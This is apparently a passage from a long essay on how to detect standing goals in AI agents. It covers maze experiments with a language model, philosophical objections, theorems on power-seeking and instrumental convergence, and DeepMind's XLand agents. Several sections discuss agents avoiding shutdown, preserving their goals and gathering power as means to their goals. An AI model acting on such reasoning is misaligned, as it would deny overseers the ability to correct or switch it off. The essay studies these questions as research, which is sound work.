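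In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without the key. With 100 pairs of runs, that gap is about four runs, which chance could easily explain. Taking the path with the key also required no extra steps. The wasted moves in the maze without a door are better evidence because they added steps.

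This covers only part of what a standing goal requires. The model was given only one kind of goal, so nobody knows whether it would also pick up the key under unrelated instructions. The prompt also explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have picked up the key in case it proved useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

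They also rotated and mirrored the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. A strong preference for one side or corner would probably have shown up in these tests.

The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activations. The probe was right for about 70% of squares and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the maze the probe decoded. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a wrong internal map. Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves.

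A probe like this could help separate ignorance from preference. A robot that goes to the yellow ball because its internal map puts the green door there has no standing goal. But the probe's categories were the agent, the goal, walls, open squares and padding, so it couldn't show whether the model represented the useless key as something to reach. The evidence is also mostly correlational. When the researchers edited the activations to move the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once.

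### The sceptics' case

Anyone who uses these measures assumes that there is a goal to measure. An influential account by the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that this assumption needs care. In his account, people can explain a system by its physics, by its design, or by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people to anticipate how bears will respond to a changing climate, whether or not bears actually have such beliefs.

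In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up on measuring goals objectively, because several intentional descriptions can predict the same system equally well, each in its own context. On their view, a score like MEG measures how well a system fits a chosen model, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with several cases based on the mouse and the cheese. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. A stone can't move, so its behaviour is also the best available to it. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is optimal for reaching the black hole. MEG is zero when the agent can't affect the outcome, but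 they reply that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. For any description of a goal, adding one more condition gives a different goal that fits the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or only want to claim it for later. Likewise, the robot's interest in the yellow ball may be an interest in yellow things, round things or things that roll.

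Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations fail when agents influence one another. If two mice choose at the same moment and each tries to predict the other, explaining either mouse's behaviour requires a model of the other's reasoning, which itself includes a model of the first mouse. Exact methods for such problems become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

Some researchers think that looking inside a system is not a satisfactory way to identify its goal. Different networks can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse looking for "something yellow" is in fact looking for cheese. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given a network's weights did no better than chance at telling which task it had learned. They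 also cite research suggesting that mice can track their progress through a task without representing a particular goal. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to say what the agents want.

### Replies to the sceptics

Some situations, such as the mazes without cheese, provide no evidence about a policy's goals. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter can get evidence about the mouse's goals by putting the cheese back in the maze.

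The failed classifier is weak evidence, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede when they say its design might be to blame. It used only the raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead probed one model's activations while it solved mazes, and recovered the rough position of its goal. This doesn't show that the model uses the information the way the probe does, but it does show that failure with weights doesn't imply failure with activations. An experimenter can also avoid the problem of the two mice by putting the agent in a maze alone or having a fixed program control the other player.

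Further tests can narrow down what a goal includes. For example, testing the robot with a yellow cube and a blue ball would show whether colour or shape attracts it. No series of tests can exclude every rival description, and Bellot and colleagues' medical example shows that descriptions which agree on all past behaviour can predict different behaviour in a new environment. But experimenters can establish that the robot has a standing goal without a complete description of it, because the definition requires only that the robot give up success under many supplied goals for something about the ball.

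Dennett's account also gives less support to the sceptics than they suggest. On that account, an observer chooses whether to describe the robot as wanting the ball, but the robot's behaviour determines whether the description predicts correctly. Suppose an experimenter concludes from a few trips that touching the ball is worth 0.1 to the robot, and that it always touches the ball on the sixth step. Discounted to the start, the ball is worth 0.1 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.074. The robot should then accept a detour of up to 2 steps when the supplied goal is 10 steps away, up to 4 steps when it is 20 away, and up to 16 steps when it is 40 away. If it went 2 steps out of its way at every distance, and never further, that would refute the estimate, and the robot would look more like it was acting from habit. If the predictions held for supplied goals that the experimenter hadn't used to make the estimate,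 r₀ would help predict behaviour that couldn't be predicted from any list of the supplied goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. For the yellow ball, those assumptions include what each supplied goal is worth, how the robot discounts future rewards and which routes it knows. Changing these assumptions changes the value of the ball and may reduce it to zero. Any rival account must still explain the two extra steps.

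## When behaviour common to all goals is only a means

A robot that touches the yellow ball under every instruction may do so only because it helps the robot carry out those instructions. If the ball is a switch that turns on the lights, for example, touching it is worth the two extra steps for almost any task. Exploring, gathering information and keeping options open also help with most goals, so a competent agent will do these things under most of the goals it receives, even if it does not value them for their own sake.

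Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from one of two rooms, each 5 steps away in opposite directions, and doesn't know which. If it guesses, it arrives after 5 steps half of the time and after 15 steps the other half. It could instead spend 2 steps checking a screen that shows where the mug is. With arrival worth 1, discounted by 0.95 a step, the two plans are worth

guess: ½ · (0.95⁵ + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.619

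check first: 0.95⁷ = 0.698

Checking the screen is just as useful when the robot is sent for a book or a hat, so it will visit the screen on every errand of this kind. Checking might suggest a goal of the robot's own only when the instruction names the room, because the robot then no longer needs the screen. Going straight to the room has a value of 0.774, and checking the screen first reduces that by 0.075.

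### Two doors

A simpler case shows how an agent with no preference can appear to have one. A robot stands in front of two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a single end state, A. The right door leads to a hall from which the robot can reach B, C or D. In each episode, experimenters supply one of the four as the goal, with equal probability. A robot with no preference between the doors goes left for A and right for the others, so it takes the right door three times in four. Someone who recorded only the doors might conclude that it prefers the right one.

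When given A as its goal, a robot with no preference between doors now goes left every time, while one that strongly prefers the right door goes right and fails. A weaker preference might show only if the robot could still reach A after going right, for instance by a longer route from the hall.

The three-in-four figure also depends on how often the experimenters supply each goal. If they supplied A in 90% of episodes, the same robot would take the right door in only 10%. If they kept the original mix of goals but announced the goal only after the robot had chosen a door, it would go right every time, because the right door gives it a 75% chance of being able to reach the goal and the left door only 25%. So even a perfectly consistent choice is weak evidence of a preference if the agent makes it before it knows its goal.

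### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied similar reasoning to very capable AI. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means are useful for so many final goals (goals an agent holds for their own sake) that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue those means. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. For instance, a machine can't fetch coffee or achieve most other goals if it has been destroyed. Later writers often group these means together as "power". The thesis is about final goals, but the reasoning applies equally to a goal that someone supplies.

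### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function. The power of a state s is then the return that the best policy could earn from there, averaged over reward functions and leaving out the reward for s itself:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

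Here V* is the value under the best policy, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, end state A has a power of ½, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three draws.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the four end states, A, B, C and D, are worth 10, 5, 2 and 0. These rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The left door is best in the 6 where A is worth 10, and the right door is best in the other 18.

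Their general result compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possibilities after the first action include a relabelled copy of those after the second, the first is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions. They also prove that agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any given state if they could settle elsewhere. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the arcade game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, although few of them resemble the game's score.

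The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. The claim that such policies would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. An action that brings more power is also not always optimal for more goals. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the action that brings less power is twice as likely to be optimal.

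Trained networks are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable parameter. If every setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n ways to lead to the hall, and no two rearrangements give the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to the hall as to A.

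In a goal-conditioned agent, the goal input is such a parameter. With the two doors, goal A sends the robot left, and replacing A with B, C or D sends it right, so n is 3. The tendency to take the right-hand door depends on the robot following its input, and a strong enough standing goal could remove it. Turner and Tadepalli contrast retargetable procedures with a "stubborn" one that makes the same choice at every setting, as a robot with an overriding standing goal of reaching A would.

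Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of the video game Montezuma's Revenge suggests that competence matters too. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most rewards for the final screen favour leaving. But DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the room, whatever the reward. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to retarget. If so, agents could develop a common tendency as they improve, without gaining any new preference.

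### Goals that fit the training

Training narrows the range of goals an agent is likely to have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the CoinRun agent, these include rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

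They then place the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training hasn't constrained the rewards of the new states, so shuffling those rewards gives other goals that fit the training equally well. If shutting down is best under one of these goals, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping its reward with that of one of those states makes it best to continue. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, so nine states would make it at least 90%.

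A state counts only if the agent can visit it often enough, and soon enough, for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. An agent with a lower discount factor therefore has fewer reasons to stay switched on.

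Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal chosen at random from those that fit its training, that the environment is finite, that no reward is negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the new situation is cut off from everything seen in training. The assumption of a random choice matters most for goal-conditioned agents, because a supplied goal usually applies to new situations as well. "Be in the green room" has a clear meaning in a building the agent has never seen, so an agent that understands it cannot rank the new rooms in just any order. The theorem is more relevant to a standing goal that the agent acquired by accident in training, since nobody knows what an agent with such a goal would favour in an unfamiliar place.

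### How long the pressure lasts

An agent without a standing goal may still seek power. If someone tells it to keep a building tidy for a year, it may resist being switched off in March because it couldn't then tidy the building in April. An agent may therefore be unsafe even if it has no goals of its own. Resisting shutdown under many long tasks is also not enough to show that it values its own survival.

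The pressure towards these behaviours lasts only while they help the agent achieve the supplied goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that convergence leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from more influence. Once the milk has arrived, the agent has no reason to stay switched on unless somebody gives it another task.

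Experimenters can use this limit by supplying goals that the suspected means doesn't serve. If an agent resists shutdown during a year-long task but complies when its goal is to switch itself off, it has shown only that it resists shutdown as a means to its supplied goal. If it keeps itself running even when it understands the instruction to switch off and could easily follow it, it is giving up success at its supplied goal for something else.

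Replacing the goal is a harder case. An agent that wants the outcome named by its current input seems to have a reason to stop people from changing that input. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but their argument is less useful for predicting behaviour, because an agent that wants an outcome would still avoid actions that led it to abandon its current goal.

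### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both object that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and may fail. Thorstad adds that people also care about other things, which is why someone who could use the money doesn't rob a bank. To support fears of catastrophe, the argument would have to show that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that the theorems don't show this.

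Gallow calculates that an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and having more choices later, but not towards survival or resources as such. Critics reply that the calculation unrealistically treats how much an agent likes one possible world as independent of how much it likes similar worlds.

Thorstad also questions whether counting goals can predict anything. If engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, the same theorems would imply that most reward functions favour going there. But if a sensible agent would treat these states as much the same, their number is a poor guide to what it will do. The same problem arises in the example of the two doors. If A's room had a lamp that could shine in ten colours, and each colour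 counted as a separate end state, 10 of the 13 end states would lie behind the left door.

When goals are supplied, the people who write the instructions determine how often each goal comes up. If nobody ever asks for a particular colour, the lamp makes no difference to how often the robot goes left. This also answers part of Thorstad's objection that shuffled values are "motivationally inert". Thorstad points out that someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 isn't merely lucky not to have those values reversed, because the reversed values play no part in the person's psychology or upbringing. But a user can replace one goal with another in the robot's input at any time, and the robot will then act on the new one. The objection still fully applies to predictions about standing goals, because nobody draws those at random from a list.

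Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney also assumes that the agent's goals are random. Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers every prospect the other does and more. Survival offers this advantage over destruction if the agent could bring about the same effects as its destruction by doing nothing. The same is true of having free information rather than going without it, because the agent can always ignore the information.

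But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict, for every pair of options, which one agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can use one of two devices. The eraser rules out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The booster gives one outcome a probability of ½ and the others ⅙ each.

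| Supplied goal | Chance of success with the eraser | Chance of success with the booster |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid B | 1 | 5/6 |
| Reach B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that only wants to satisfy its instruction uses the eraser to avoid B and the booster to reach it. An agent that understood both devices but chose the booster under both instructions would give up a sixth of its chance of avoiding B. Opposite goals can therefore help distinguish a means from a standing goal, because they often require different kinds of power.

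Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It may predict little in a world where many agents keep one another in check and seeking power is risky.

### When a means outlives its use

An agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Suppose holding a key raises an agent's chance of success by 0.5 under nine goals out of ten and does nothing for the tenth. Averaged over all ten goals, the key is worth 0.45. A network that learns only this average will also value the key at 0.45 under the tenth goal. Practice at the tenth goal would correct the error, but the error will remain if that goal never comes up in training.

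The same could happen at the two doors if training rarely supplied A. Like the mouse that always ran to the corner, a robot that always went right might then lose too little reward for training to remove the habit. According to *AGI safety from first principles*, an agent that always earned reward for gathering resources might also adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible. The essay notes that even in people, it is hard to tell how much of the pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about its uses and how much from an evolved drive.

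A habit of collecting keys may begin as a mistake about what keys are for. To find out whether it has become a standing goal, experimenters could remove every lock, show the agent that it can succeed without keys, and place keys off its route under many unrelated goals. An agent that had collected keys only as a means should stop once it learns that they are useless. If its weights no longer change, it may be able to learn this only through its memory of the current episode. Even so, if the agent keeps making detours for keys under every goal, and finds new routes to them when the usual one is blocked, collecting keys meets the definition of a standing goal, however the habit began.

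Thorstad says the agent trained to open chests developed an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, but considers such errors much less likely in systems trained on vast amounts of text. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it rejected the idea as inefficient. But Arghal and colleagues' language model collected useless keys, which suggests that being able to explain why a habit is wasteful doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it.

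## What XLand agents do whatever goal they hold

DeepMind's XLand agents, which trained on millions of tasks, are a good place to look for habits that persist under every goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the training and how the agents behaved when goals were easy, puzzling or impossible, or changed halfway through. The researchers weren't looking for standing goals, so they ran few of the controls that would identify one. The agents are useful here as evidence of what this kind of training leaves behind, but they are small by later standards and aren't a guide to what agents can do now.

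### Goals made of simple relations

An XLand world is a landscape of floors and ramps at different heights, with a wall on each side. A program assembles it from tiles and places black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it. Up to three players move around and pick up objects with a beam. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freezing gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting place.

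The goals use four relations: being near, being on, seeing and holding. "Near" means within a metre. Applied to particular players, objects and floors, these give 212 basic statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent", and a goal can also use their negations. Goals join the statements with "and" and "or". In the games that the researchers used for testing, a goal had up to three options, and each option had up to three statements that all had to be true at once. For example:

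(I hold a purple sphere **and** I am near a yellow sphere) **or** (I see the opponent)

There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with just three options of three statements each. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step on which all the statements in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so an agent would score 900 if its goal held throughout.

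The agent sees the world through a low-resolution camera at its own position. It also receives its own goal, but not other players' goals. It never observes its reward. The reward changes the network's weights during training, but the part that chooses actions has to work out from the images whether the goal holds.

### A memory that receives no goal

The design of the network affects what could persist from one goal to the next. The agent's memory is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. It processes what the agent observes but doesn't receive the goal. The goal-attention module then uses the goal to select what is relevant from that memory. Another small network predicts which of the goal's statements are currently true, and the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

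The goal-attention module treats the goal as a whole and also treats each option as a goal in its own right. It relies on a simple fact about "or". Any behaviour that satisfies A also satisfies "A or B", so the best possible return for the combined goal can't be lower than for either option:

V*(A or B) ≥ the larger of V*(A) and V*(B)

If the module's estimate for option A is higher than its estimate for the whole goal, the module moves the agent's internal state towards what it would be if A were the only goal. After training, the estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as the estimate for each option about 90% of the time.

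An agent with this design could still have a standing goal, since the layers that choose actions could favour the same outcome whatever the input. But an old goal can affect the agent's memory only through what the agent saw and did while pursuing it.

### Which goals the agent practised

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. So before using a task, the training program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent didn't score highly too often but beat the random policy often enough, and the random policy did badly. The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained side by side, and the program periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changed the copy's settings.

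This filter probably breaks an assumption behind the argument that no outcome earns more reward than its opposite on average, namely that designers supply every condition as often as its opposite. XLand's generator uses negations freely, but the filter would tend to reject a goal such as "I am not holding the yellow sphere", because it is true from the first step and a random policy would usually score well on it. "I am holding the yellow sphere" would pass. Negations remain mainly as parts of longer goals, or in games where another player works against them. The agents therefore probably practised far more goals that required them to change something than goals that required them to leave things alone.

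The filter also removes impossible goals, because the agent can't outscore the random policy if both always score zero. The agents therefore learned their behavior under impossible goals, and under goals that need no effort, from pursuing other goals.

### Two generations that earned reward for change

An untrained agent in XLand rarely reaches its goal, and ordinary reward can discourage it from touching anything. If the goal happens to hold already, moving an object may turn a reward of 1 into 0, and the agent can't see which it is getting. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and for the first two they used a different reward, which they call *self reward-play*:

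reward at step t = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is 1 if the goal holds at step t and 0 if it doesn't. The agent earns 1 when the goal becomes true and another 1 when it becomes false again. The researchers also set the discount factor to 0 at each change, so rewards after the change didn't count. The agent therefore learned to bring about the next change as quickly as possible.

Suppose the goal is "the black cube is on the red floor". One agent puts the cube there on the tenth step and leaves it, while another moves it on or off that floor every ten steps.

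| | Leaves the cube in place | Keeps moving it on and off |
|---|---|---|
| Total ordinary reward | about 890 | about 450 |
| Total self reward-play reward | 1 | about 90 |

Under this formula, replacing a goal with its opposite doesn't change the reward, because each rₜ becomes 1 − rₜ and |rₜ − rₜ₋₁| stays the same. The same behaviour therefore earned the same reward whether the goal was "hold the sphere" or "don't hold the sphere". In these two generations, the goal input specified which fact about the world the agent should keep changing, but training did not reward one state of that fact over the other.

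Generations three to five trained on ordinary reward. Each new generation also began by imitating the best agent of the previous one for its first 4 billion steps, but only at moments when it had just gone without reward:

imitation penalty at step t = (1 − rₜ₋₁) · (difference from the teacher's action probabilities)

The third generation therefore learned from its teacher what to do while a goal was unmet, but it was not trained to copy the teacher's habit of undoing a goal once it was met.

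The second generation earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but often not much. Stooke and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of what a set of trained agents could achieve. On nine tasks out of ten, the second generation scored at least 23% and the fifth at least 82%. The median score rose from 79% to 112%. By the fifth generation, each agent had trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, according to DeepMind.

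### When the goal is within reach

The final agent earned some reward on every computer-generated test task that a human could solve, although none of these tasks had appeared in training. This is a low standard, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. On 42 hand-designed tasks, the agent earned an average reward of 585, but it earned nothing on six of them.

In one detailed example, the agent had a goal with three options. One was to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, both of which it could see at the start. Its internal estimate was highest for this option, and it went for the pyramid. About two and a half seconds into the episode, it glimpsed a yellow sphere. The estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent carried the pyramid to the sphere instead.

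The agent switched between two outcomes that were both options within the supplied goal, and the goal-attention module exists to make such switches. An observer who didn't know the goal might think the agent had changed its mind about what it wanted. The example is evidence that the agent can pursue a supplied goal flexibly, but not that it has a preference the goal didn't contain.

### When the agent sees no route

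The most suggestive behaviour appeared when the agent had no obvious way to succeed. In one world it had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, but no ramp led there. Training worlds always had connecting ramps, so the agent had never faced this situation. It moved around the raised block and began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed leaning against the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

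Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been throwing objects to look for a ramp underneath, or because it had learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it didn't know what to do. DeepMind shows the agents reaching the pyramid in several different ways, but cautions that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", even though they recur. The paper's appendix lists a similar climbing task among the six on which the agent never earned reward, so its success with the slab may have depended heavily on the layout or on luck.

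In another test the agent had three cubes in an open room. The black and yellow cubes both had to be near the purple one but not near each other, which requires a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together. From about ten seconds in, it repeatedly looked at the cubes and rearranged them. At about 50 seconds it reached an arrangement that worked, looked again, and stopped moving them.

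The agent couldn't see its reward, so it must have recognised the arrangement from the images when it stopped. With 70 seconds left, it could have gone on rearranging things, losing one point for every step on which the arrangement was broken. It didn't, so if it valued rearranging things for its own sake, it valued that less than the points it would have lost. This was a single illustrative episode, though, and a weaker preference might show only when the agent would lose almost no points by acting on it.

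Throwing or shuffling objects doesn't make an agent less successful while it has no better plan, so neither example shows a standing goal. The throwing is better described as instrumental behaviour if it helps the agent find a solution, or as default behaviour if the agent does it when nothing else applies.

### When the goal is impossible, or needs no effort

A few percent of the generated test tasks were impossible. Some required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In one, a rare physics fault put a necessary object out of reach. The agents earned no reward on these tasks.

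The agents' behaviour when given goals they couldn't achieve would be good evidence about standing goals, because an agent in that position loses nothing by pursuing another goal. Stooke and colleagues report that the agents got no reward but don't describe what they did. An agent with zero reward could have stood still, thrown objects for two minutes or followed the other player around. Even a description would need careful interpretation, because an agent that doesn't recognise a goal as impossible may still be trying to achieve it.

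One hand-designed task resembles the impossible ones but has a solution. The agent has to get another player onto a particular floor, and that player's policy is to follow the agent, so the agent only needs to lead it there. The agent never did this, but after 30 minutes of further training on an easy version of the task it succeeded consistently, which suggests that it had lacked a skill rather than been pursuing another goal.

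Goals that are always true, such as "I see the purple sphere or I don't see the purple sphere", would reveal an agent's default behaviour more cleanly than impossible ones. The agent gets a reward of 900 whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, as Stooke and colleagues prove. They left such goals out of the test set because scores on them don't distinguish good agents from bad ones. If an agent carried the yellow cube around under many different always-true goals, and did so more than it handled other objects, the cube would be a candidate for a standing goal. Experimenters could then check whether the agent would give up reward to carry it.

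One task in the hand-designed set, Stay Where You Spawn, rewards the agent for remaining where it starts. The appendix records that the agent earned some reward, but it could have done so by standing still for a single step. The amount of reward it lost by wandering off would show how strongly it tended to act when no action was needed.

### When the goal changes halfway

During training, an agent kept the same goal for a whole episode. To find out whether it could cope with a change of goal, Stooke and colleagues took 500 test tasks with simple goals, each a single statement, and made the other players stand still. After the agent had pursued one goal for a minute, the researchers gave it a different one for the remaining two minutes and scored only those two minutes. For comparison, they ran the same tasks with an agent whose memory they erased when the goal changed.

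The two scores were nearly identical. An agent that kept pursuing its original goal would have done worse than one with no memory of having pursued it. The result is therefore good evidence that supplied goals don't turn into standing goals within an episode. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the network's design is partly responsible, because its memory doesn't receive the goal.

But two small effects could have cancelled out. The agent that kept its memory had already spent a minute exploring the world, which should have helped it find things. If this helped about as much as returning to its old goal hurt, it would still have scored the same as the agent with no memory. A record of how often each agent revisited the objects named in the first goal would show whether this happened.

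The experiment also can't detect a standing goal that was there from the start, because such a goal would lower both agents' scores by the same number of points. And since the researchers changed the goal themselves, the results don't show whether an agent would have tried to prevent the change or bring it about.

### Following players and falling into gaps

Stooke and colleagues describe some behaviours as generally useful rather than ideal for any particular task. The agent seeks out another player to see what they are doing, "irrespective of its goal". It also tags a player who is holding an object related to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it.

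The phrase about seeking out players is ambiguous, because "its goal" could mean the agent's goal or the other player's. If it means the agent's, seeking out players is the closest thing in the paper to a behaviour that occurs under every goal. But the agent can't see the other players' goals, and many of its own goals depend on where those players are or what they are holding, so watching them is useful in the same way as checking a screen that shows where the mug is.

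In hide and seek, the final agent stayed right beside the other player when its goal was to see the opponent. When its goal was to stay out of the opponent's sight, it moved away, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform. So it doesn't approach other players under every goal. It could still have a weaker attraction to them, which experimenters could test for by giving it goals that have nothing to do with other players and placing a motionless player a few steps off its route. If the agent still detoured to the player after seeing that the player never moved, the detour would be hard to explain as gathering information.

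Tagging is easier to explain. If another player has the cube the agent needs, removing that player usually helps, and the agent has little information about whether the player would have cooperated. The behaviour depends on which object the current goal mentions, so it changes with the goal.

The agent also had a habit that reduced its success. In one hand-designed task, it needed to bridge a gap to reach the target, but it fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds contained no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent acts as if it can't get trapped.

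This habit could affect any goal that involves crossing a gap, and it reduces the agent's reward, but it isn't a standing goal. Nothing suggests that the agent aims to be at the bottom. If it merely misjudged the gap, it should stay away after learning what happens there.

### Recognising that a goal holds

Stooke and colleagues also looked for information inside the network. They recorded its activity at 180,000 moments and fitted a grid of 900 points to the recordings, so that similar patterns of activity fell on the same or neighbouring points. They then tested whether a moment's position on the grid predicted facts about the agent's situation, and counted a fact as present if the prediction was at least 80% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

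The network's activity showed whether the agent was in the first half of the episode, whether it was holding an object and whether its goal was currently satisfied. It didn't show whether the agent had correctly judged every statement in the goal, including those in options it wasn't pursuing. The agent seems to have kept track mainly of the option it was pursuing.

The most relevant finding is that the agent entered the same kind of internal state after satisfying different goals. Its internal activity at the end of the episode with the slab looked much like that at the end of the episode with the yellow sphere. Stooke and colleagues say the agent was in a "content" state.

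The word goes beyond the evidence, because it suggests that in both cases the agent got something it wanted, namely a satisfied goal. The grid shows that the agent can recognise success, but not that it would pursue success for its own sake. A satisfaction-seeker would need a general way to register that its goal holds, but so would an outcome-seeker, which has to know when to stop moving the cubes. The training also directly encouraged the network to represent success. Researchers trained one part of it to predict which statements were true and other parts to predict future reward, which depends heavily on whether the goal already holds.

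### Is the throwing a leftover?

Self reward-play suggests a third explanation for the object-throwing. The first two generations of agents earned reward by changing facts about the world as quickly as they could. Later generations earned no reward for change itself, but the third imitated its teacher only when its goal was unmet. The agent in the world without a ramp also had an unmet goal. The habit of disturbing things could have passed down through imitation.

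The habit would then have had to survive three generations of training on ordinary reward. It could have, because the task filter removed worlds in which the agent could make no progress, and in the remaining worlds the habit may have reduced reward only slightly. But agents could also have learned it from scratch through ordinary reward. Many XLand goals require two objects to be near each other, and an agent that moves objects about will sometimes meet such a goal by accident.

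The behaviour of the fourth-generation agent shows how easily the effects of self reward-play and ordinary reward could be confused. The agent had to keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. It repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward briefly each time the sphere fell. This looks just like the on-and-off behaviour that self reward-play encouraged, but here it also earned ordinary reward. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block it with its body, often pinning it against the wall, which let the agent earn reward without moving.

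No one has tested whether the throwing is a residue of self reward-play. Researchers could train one line of agents with self reward-play and another with a different aid to exploration until both were equally competent, then put them in the same worlds without ramps. They could also give the agents goals that are always true. If only the agents trained with self reward-play threw objects about, the habit would be left over from that training, not a response to any current instruction or reward. To count as a standing goal, it would also have to continue when it made the agent less successful.

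### What later agents added

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, a successor from DeepMind that experiments much more systematically. AdA was trained in a version of XLand with added rules that change objects when certain conditions hold. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come near each other, and a purple cube might appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them. In training it had one to six attempts at each task. The world was reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory.

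In one test task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. With only one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations. With more attempts, it found the solution and then went to the right objects more and more directly. Its score improved with extra attempts on over 80% of test tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as human players.

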